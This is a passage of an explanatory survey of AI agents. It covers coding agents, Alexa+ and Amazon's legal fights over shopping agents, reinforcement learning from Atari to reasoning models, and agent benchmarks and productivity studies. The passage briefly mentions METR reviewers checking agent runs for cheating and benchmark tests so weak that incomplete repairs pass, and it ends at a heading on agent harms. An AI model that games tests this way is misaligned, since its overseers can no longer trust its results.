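Agents first became widely useful in programming. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May. Both can search a project, edit its files and run commands, as in the shop example. Better models account for much of the improvement over AutoGPT, but code also suits agents unusually well because it is text, tests reveal many mistakes within seconds, and programmers already use software that can restore earlier versions of a file.

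Coding agents also changed what a single action could do. Instead of calling a tool 200 times to rename something in 200 files, a model can write a ten-line program that does it in one step. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift from fixed tool calls to this approach, which they call "code as action". Fewer steps leave fewer chances for error, although a mistake in the program can affect all 200 files.

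Leading models of 2025 could take in 200,000 tokens or more, but a long project still fills up the history. One remedy is to divide the work among several agents. In the simplest arrangement, a lead agent splits the task and gives each part to another agent, which has its own history and returns only a short report. Arunkumar and colleagues also describe chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, and meshes, which have no central coordinator. Researchers had tried such teams since 2023, and by 2026 commercial coding agents used them.

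In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a team of 16 agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000, and produced some 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, so that no other agent would start on it. Working in parallel was faster while there were many separate tests to pass. But compiling Linux was one enormous task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini had to divide up the problem for them. He compiled most of Linux with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one, which gave each agent different bugs to find.

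Many businesses prefer to give agents less freedom. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, developers increasingly fix the order of the main stages and decide in advance where a person must give approval, but leave smaller decisions within each stage to the model.

### Alexa+ and its "experts"

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant rebuilt around language models. Amazon (2025) says Alexa+ connects to tens of thousands of services and devices, which it organises into "experts". An expert is a group of systems, tools and instructions for one type of task, such as controlling lights or booking a table. The experts resemble the old Alexa's domains, but language models now choose among them and can combine several in one request. For example, a user can ask Alexa+ to book a table for lunch and then text a friend the details.

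In a separate account of the engineering, Amazon says it built software that lets language models make several calls to other services in a row. But the models gave different answers to the same question and sometimes hallucinated, which is tolerable in conversation but not when the assistant controls devices in someone's home. Amazon therefore had Alexa+ base its answers on outside information, including news from more than 200 publishers. People also expect a voice assistant to answer quickly, and larger models tend to be slower. Software sends each request to the model that suits it best, and the available models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

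Amazon gave Alexa+ the ability to use the websites of companies that lack a suitable interface. In its example, a user has a broken oven, and Alexa+ goes to Thumbtack, a site for hiring tradespeople, finds a repairer, arranges the visit and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". Amazon's announcement gives no figures for how often such tasks succeed.

By July 2026, everyone in the United States and Canada could use Alexa+ for $19.99 a month, or free with an Amazon Prime membership. People in Brazil, Mexico, the UK and five other European countries had early access. India followed in September, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026), and Japan on 29 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Alexa+ has also reached Australia, according to TechRadar's *G’day, Alexa+*.

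### Who may send an agent into Amazon's shop?

Amazon was developing Alexa+'s ability to use other companies' websites while trying to keep other companies' agents off its own. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for the user. A federal court barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August.

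The appeals court's decision depended on where each part of the agent loop ran. Comet's assistant runs in the browser on the user's computer (杨, *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, 2026). It sends screenshots and the user's request to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court held that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's shop, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law. Courts might therefore treat an agent differently if its browser runs in its developer's data centre. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

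Amazon then relied more on its terms of use. On 20 September it began to block Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, and the next day it filed a revised complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The Next Web's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (2026) reports that Amazon objects to Muse because it does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon holds that shopping agents in general should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. By that standard, Alexa+ would also have to stay off any website whose owner objected.

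Money is at stake as well as security. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the advertisements. Amazon also has its own agent to protect, Alexa for Shopping, which more than 400 million customers used in the year to October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said few people buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". Even so, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's Muse by October, and Meta says shopping is its most common use.

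In late November the two companies were discussing a deal to let Muse back in, according to people familiar with the talks (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). They were mainly negotiating over advertising and how Muse would present Amazon's search results.

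## Learning by trial and error, from Atari games to reasoning models

The agent loop lets a language model act, but a model trained only to continue text often chooses its actions badly. Much of the improvement since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used on video games a decade earlier.

### One move in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks and scores points by breaking them. The *state* is the situation the system must act in. Here it is the last four screens, because a single screen does not show which way the ball is moving. An *action* is a choice such as left or right, and the *reward* is the change in the score. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the whole game.

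A point may come long after the move that earned it. *Q-learning*, a method from 1989, deals with this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*. The value is the total reward to expect from taking that action and playing well from then on. After every move, the estimate changes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

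Suppose "left" has a value of 2.0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The system moves left, the ball breaks a brick for one point, and the best action in the next state has a value of 2.0. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8, so the value of "left" rises to 2.0 + 0.5 × (2.8 − 2.0) = 2.4. The previous move earned no points but led to a state whose best action now has a value of 2.4. If that earlier move had a value of 1.0, its next target is 0 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, and its value rises to 1.58. In this way, credit for the brick passes back one move at a time to the moves that set it up.

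### Seven Atari games

A table of values for every possible set of screens would be far too large. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a small convolutional network. The network takes four greyscale screens of 84 by 84 pixels and outputs one value for each action. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target. The system starts by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

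Successive screens are nearly identical, and the network's training examples depend on its own play, so if it currently favours moving left, most of them come from the left side of the screen. The team therefore stored the last million frames and trained on random samples of them, a technique called *experience replay*. The system performed much worse without it, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

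| Game | Random moves | Network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The expert had practised each game for about two hours. Mnih and colleagues say the network scored poorly in the last three games because those games require long-term strategies. A 2015 version reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games, but it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game the player must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Random moves almost never get that far, so the network had no reward to learn from. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

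### AlphaGo's two networks and its search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Go therefore has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo examined only a tiny fraction of these. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on promising moves. A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can evaluate a line of play without finishing it.

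The policy network first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and it predicted their moves 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat those from games it lost. After this training, it beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

Self-play also supplied the value network's training data. When the team trained the network on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

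To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. At each turn, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of those simulations. (The full formula also scales the second term.) If Q is 0.50, P is 0.6 and N is 9, the move scores 0.56. Another move with a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.3 and an N of 1 scores 0.60, so the search tries that one next. Trying the move shrinks its bonus, and a bad result also lowers its average.

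When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end, then updates Q for every move along the way. After the simulations finish, it plays the move it tried most often. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is probably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

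AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, a result experts had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, without using any human games. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. DeepMind then applied the same method to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the resulting program, AlphaZero, examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while the leading chess program, Stockfish, examined 70 million.

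### Why these programs stayed in their games

AlphaGo's search needs the rules of Go to compute exactly which position follows each move. There are no such rules for predicting which page an airline's website will show after a click, or how a customer will reply to an email.

Mistakes in a game also do almost no harm, so a system can practice at length. The 2015 Atari system trained on about 38 days' worth of play in each game, and AlphaGo's value network alone was trained on data from 30 million games. An agent that learned to buy plane tickets this way would waste money on many wrong tickets before it learned to buy the right ones.

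Each network also learned only from its own game. DeepMind used the same design and settings for all the Atari games but trained a separate network for each one, starting from random weights. A person trying Montezuma's Revenge for the first time already knows what a key is for, so they can make progress long before earning any points.

### Answers that a computer can check

A language model learns about keys and airlines from its pretraining text. It can also solve some hard mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, so training has correct answers to reward. RLHF had already built on what models learned in pretraining, but its reward came from a model that only approximates people's preferences.

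In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's results directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists compilers, software tests, proof checkers and programs that compare a final answer with the right one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on such checks, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, as RLHF with the reward model replaced. A model can again practise freely, attempting the same problem thousands of times without harming anyone.

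### OpenAI's o1 and the value of a longer answer

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely used *reasoning model*, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working.

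OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is unlikely to be correct.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a scoring model | 93% |

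Accuracy rose when the model had more reinforcement learning and when it used more computation to answer. In both cases, each doubling of the computation added roughly the same number of points. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on visual puzzles, found a similar pattern for o1 and its successor o3.

A longer answer helps partly because the network does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Writing out the steps lets it do more calculation before it gives a final answer, and each step can build on the earlier ones. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search. AlphaGo needed a separate program to list and explore moves, whereas o1 tries out alternatives within its own text.

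The method helped most with problems that have definite answers. People preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, and published few details of its training.

### Four answers to one question

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model together with an account of how it had trained it, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team began with R1-Zero, an experiment that used no human examples of reasoning. It took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and had it write 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned a reward if its final result was right and another if it kept the reasoning separate from the result. The training rule compares each answer's reward,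 *r*, with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model writes four answers. Two give 53, one gives 50 and one gives 47. The right answer is 47, because adding the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 gives 53 but counts the six multiples of 15 twice. Without the reward for layout, the four rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets A = 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

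Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to A. This reinforces any pointless remark in the right answer along with the step that subtracts the six duplicates. But useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so over the roughly 5.3 million answers used in R1-Zero's training, they are reinforced more.

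If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, because the rule gives more weight to whichever result is rarer in the group. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the group. Comparing answers within a group also saves computation, because it removes the need for a second network, about as large as the first, which the usual method at the time trained to predict the reward.

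The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that taking the most common of 64 answers gave 86.7%. A later version reports 77.9% for a single attempt. Nobody had told the model to write at length, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, presumably because longer ones were more often right. It also began to use the word "wait" much more when rechecking its work. One intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

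R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it was poor at tasks such as writing. To make R1, the version meant for users, the team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned it again on a broader mix of tasks and ran another round of reinforcement learning. They also added a reward based on the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

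DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. DeepSeek described its method openly, which had a large effect on other researchers. One of them says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that "almost all work in 2025 so far" on reinforcement learning in language models may have drawn on R1.

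### From single answers to whole tasks

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but the same rule can train an agent. The model produces 16 complete runs of the agent loop instead of 16 answers. For the online shop with the faulty discount, each run would start with a fresh copy of the code, and the reward would be 1 if all twelve tests passed at the end. Training would then make the model more likely to produce the text and tool calls from the successful runs, such as reading the price file before editing it. The tool results come from other software, so the model does not have to learn to produce them.

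Developers have to build these practice environments, and each run takes far longer than checking a number. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking was slow, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot on those tasks. A long run also produces very little information, since fifty turns may end in a single pass or fail, and a failure does not show which turn caused it.

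OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3, released in April 2025, to use tools. It also trained the model behind its Codex agent on real programming tasks. Unlike programming tasks, many office tasks have no test suite to check the result. Software can check whether an agent put a report in the right folder, but a person or another model has to judge whether the report is good.

### New abilities, or old ones used more often?

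DeepSeek's team concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning". The pretraining text for its base model contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. (DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, Scientific American reports.)

Yue and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without adding any that the base model could not have produced. They gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models matched or overtook them.

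A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), three recent base models solved between 90% and 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems within 32 attempts. A fourth, from DeepSeek, scored close to zero on the same group of tests. These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than they seem, because recent base models were probably trained on a lot of reasoning written by earlier reasoning models.

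Success within many attempts is also hard to use, because someone without the answer key still has to find the right answer among them. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small model trained on R1's answers solved 28.2% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 81.9% within 256, nearly as many as the full R1 solved in one attempt. Even 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

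Better evidence that base models already have these abilities is how little it takes to bring them out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that base models already check their work and go back after mistakes, and that starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The study itself concludes that the training adds "a few decisions the base model would not make". DeepSeek's figures fit this view. Its base model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 59.0% after fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples, which can hardly have taught it much mathematics.

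A model that never produces a correct solution receives no reward, so it seemingly cannot learn. On the opposing side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that training can overcome this limit by improving smaller steps on problems the model can already solve, then combining them into solutions that the base model did not produce.

For example, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will complete the long one 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but nobody would have seen it produce the whole solution. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether succeeding once in a million attempts counts as already having the ability.

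AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became far stronger than any human player, which shows that reinforcement learning can go well beyond its starting point when practice is plentiful and the reward is reliable. Published comparisons of base models and reasoning models mostly use open models with fairly short training, so they may understate what much longer training adds.

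## What agents can do, as measured from 2023 to 2026

The first widely used tests of agents relied on tasks that software can check, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. Later tests added long projects and work that only a person can judge, and agents do worse on those.

### SWE-bench: repairs to real software

*SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each begins with an issue, a note that reports a fault or asks for a change. The model receives the issue and the project's code, and has to edit the code. Software then runs the tests that came with the original human fix, along with older tests that must still pass. Claude 2, the best model of 2023, solved 45 of the problems (1.96%).

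The tasks were difficult partly because Claude 2 had to write its edit in a single reply and could not run anything. In spring 2024, researchers at Princeton put GPT-4 in an agent loop with commands for searching and editing files, and it solved 12.5% of the tasks.

Some problems were unfair, so OpenAI had programmers check the problems and published 500 of them as a new benchmark (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Claude Opus 4.5 later solved 80.9% of these, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. By then the score was no longer very informative. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, Useful Machines reports. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 reject correct repairs, an honest programmer could score at most about 84%. The original repairs are also public, and The Decoder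 reports that three leading models could reproduce some of them from memory. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended switching to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

Opus 4.5 scored only 45.9% on the new test. Clauday concludes that half of its apparent skill was leakage, but the new tasks are also longer, so the two scores don't show how much of the drop came from leakage and how much from difficulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the new test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and stopped recommending the test. The best score is higher than the roughly 70% possible if models failed every broken task, so models must be passing many of them. Some broken tasks have tests so weak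 that an incomplete repair passes. Others require details that the instructions leave out, which a model can only guess or remember.

The rise from 2% to 80% reflects a great improvement, even though the tests differ. But the scores don't measure whether agents can decide what needs fixing, or whether the project's maintainers would accept the new code.

### Timing tasks by how long people need

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon* because the percentage of problems solved gives little idea of how large a job an agent can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

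METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, with much the same instructions as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve, which can be written as:

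P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the InstructGPT reward model. Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 0.7. The model's chance of success on a two-hour task is σ(0), or 50%. A half-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the chance rises to σ(2 × 0.7) = σ(1.4), or 80%. On an eight-hour task, it falls to 20%. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

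In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At seven months per doubling, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would reach a working month in just under four years.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 50 minutes | – |
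| o3 | 2025 | about 110 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours is almost eight doublings, or about one every five months, though the figures come from different versions of the test.

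A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task. Someone who already knows a project may do the same work much faster, so the horizon is closer to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time.

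### Longer than the test can measure

The margins widened in 2026 because METR was running out of difficult tasks. It had enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, but only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had human times that were measured rather than estimated (METR, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take people 16 hours or more. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too low, although she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

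Choices in the analysis matter more at this end of the scale. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one statistical mistake that month lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error in them could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than any single horizon, unless METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

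Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and concludes that it is much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon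 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, but their progress remained exponential on tasks that software can check.

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

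In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to attribute to weak tests or memorised repairs, because people compared the finished work.

The index excludes projects that require a freelancer to talk to the client or work in a team. It also doesn't count the work of checking results. At a success rate of 41.3%, nearly six in ten results are still not good enough, and a client who cannot tell which ones must check them all.

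Results also depend on the standard. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### The open problems solved in 2026

Open problems in mathematics test ability without a benchmark. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

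On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. A low success rate matters less in mathematics because a failed attempt uses only computation and a proof can be checked. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer verify the proof.

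People still chose the problems and often guided the work. In December the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents at Google DeepMind that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which is about the statistics of objects called class groups. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

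### Records from inside the AI companies

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and in 2026 some published figures about their own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later the company published success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished without human help:

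| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are much lower than expected from METR's chart. With the slope in the earlier example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 84% of three-hour tasks. Success varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These rates don't account for the cost, which reaches $23,000 a day for some researchers, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

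Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He calculates that the chart's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. The exact ratios mean little, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index, in a range where METR called its own measurements unreliable. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would have finished eventually. But Naam is right that the chart overstates what agents can do in real work, and METR gives much the same reason, which is that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs.

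Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

### Are programmers faster with AI?

Success rates do not measure how much time people save. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

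These developers knew their code extremely well, so the AI gave them little new information, and checking its suggestions took time. The trial is good evidence that programmers cannot reliably judge their own speed. It did not show that AI slows down programmers in general, and the tools changed soon afterward.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less time, with a margin of error that also included a small slowdown. Both figures probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it, presumably including those on which it helped most.

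### How fast will ability change the economy?

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that economic change would take decades even if AI improved quickly. After a method is invented, companies have to build products on it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing the steam engine with a motor helped little until owners redesigned the building and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They expected adoption to be slower still in hospitals and other places where errors are dangerous.

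Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI spreads differently because a doctor or lawyer can start using a chatbot right away, without waiting for an employer to rebuild anything. Their more important objection was that AI companies can use AI to improve AI. Only a handful of willing companies need to change for that to happen, and the resulting systems might then do much of the work of reorganising the rest of the economy.

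Evidence from 2026 has made parts of the sceptical case out of date. The 19% slowdown and the 2.5% score on freelance projects no longer describe current tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the British experiment, an AI model raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. That result counts against the prediction, though giving away 21 pence is only slightly against a person's interests.

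Their argument about adoption has held up better. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, which is extremely fast adoption for any product, but worldwide call-centre employment has fallen only 5.3% from its peak. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

The best test of the AI Futures Project's second objection comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most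 of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Google DeepMind reported that October that its own progress had not accelerated significantly. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains.

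## Harms from agents

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when a person acts on it. Judges, lawyers and clerks had a chance to notice the court decisions that ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz. An agent's mistake can take effect as soon as the software around the model runs a tool call, before anyone reads the call.

### Two deleted databases

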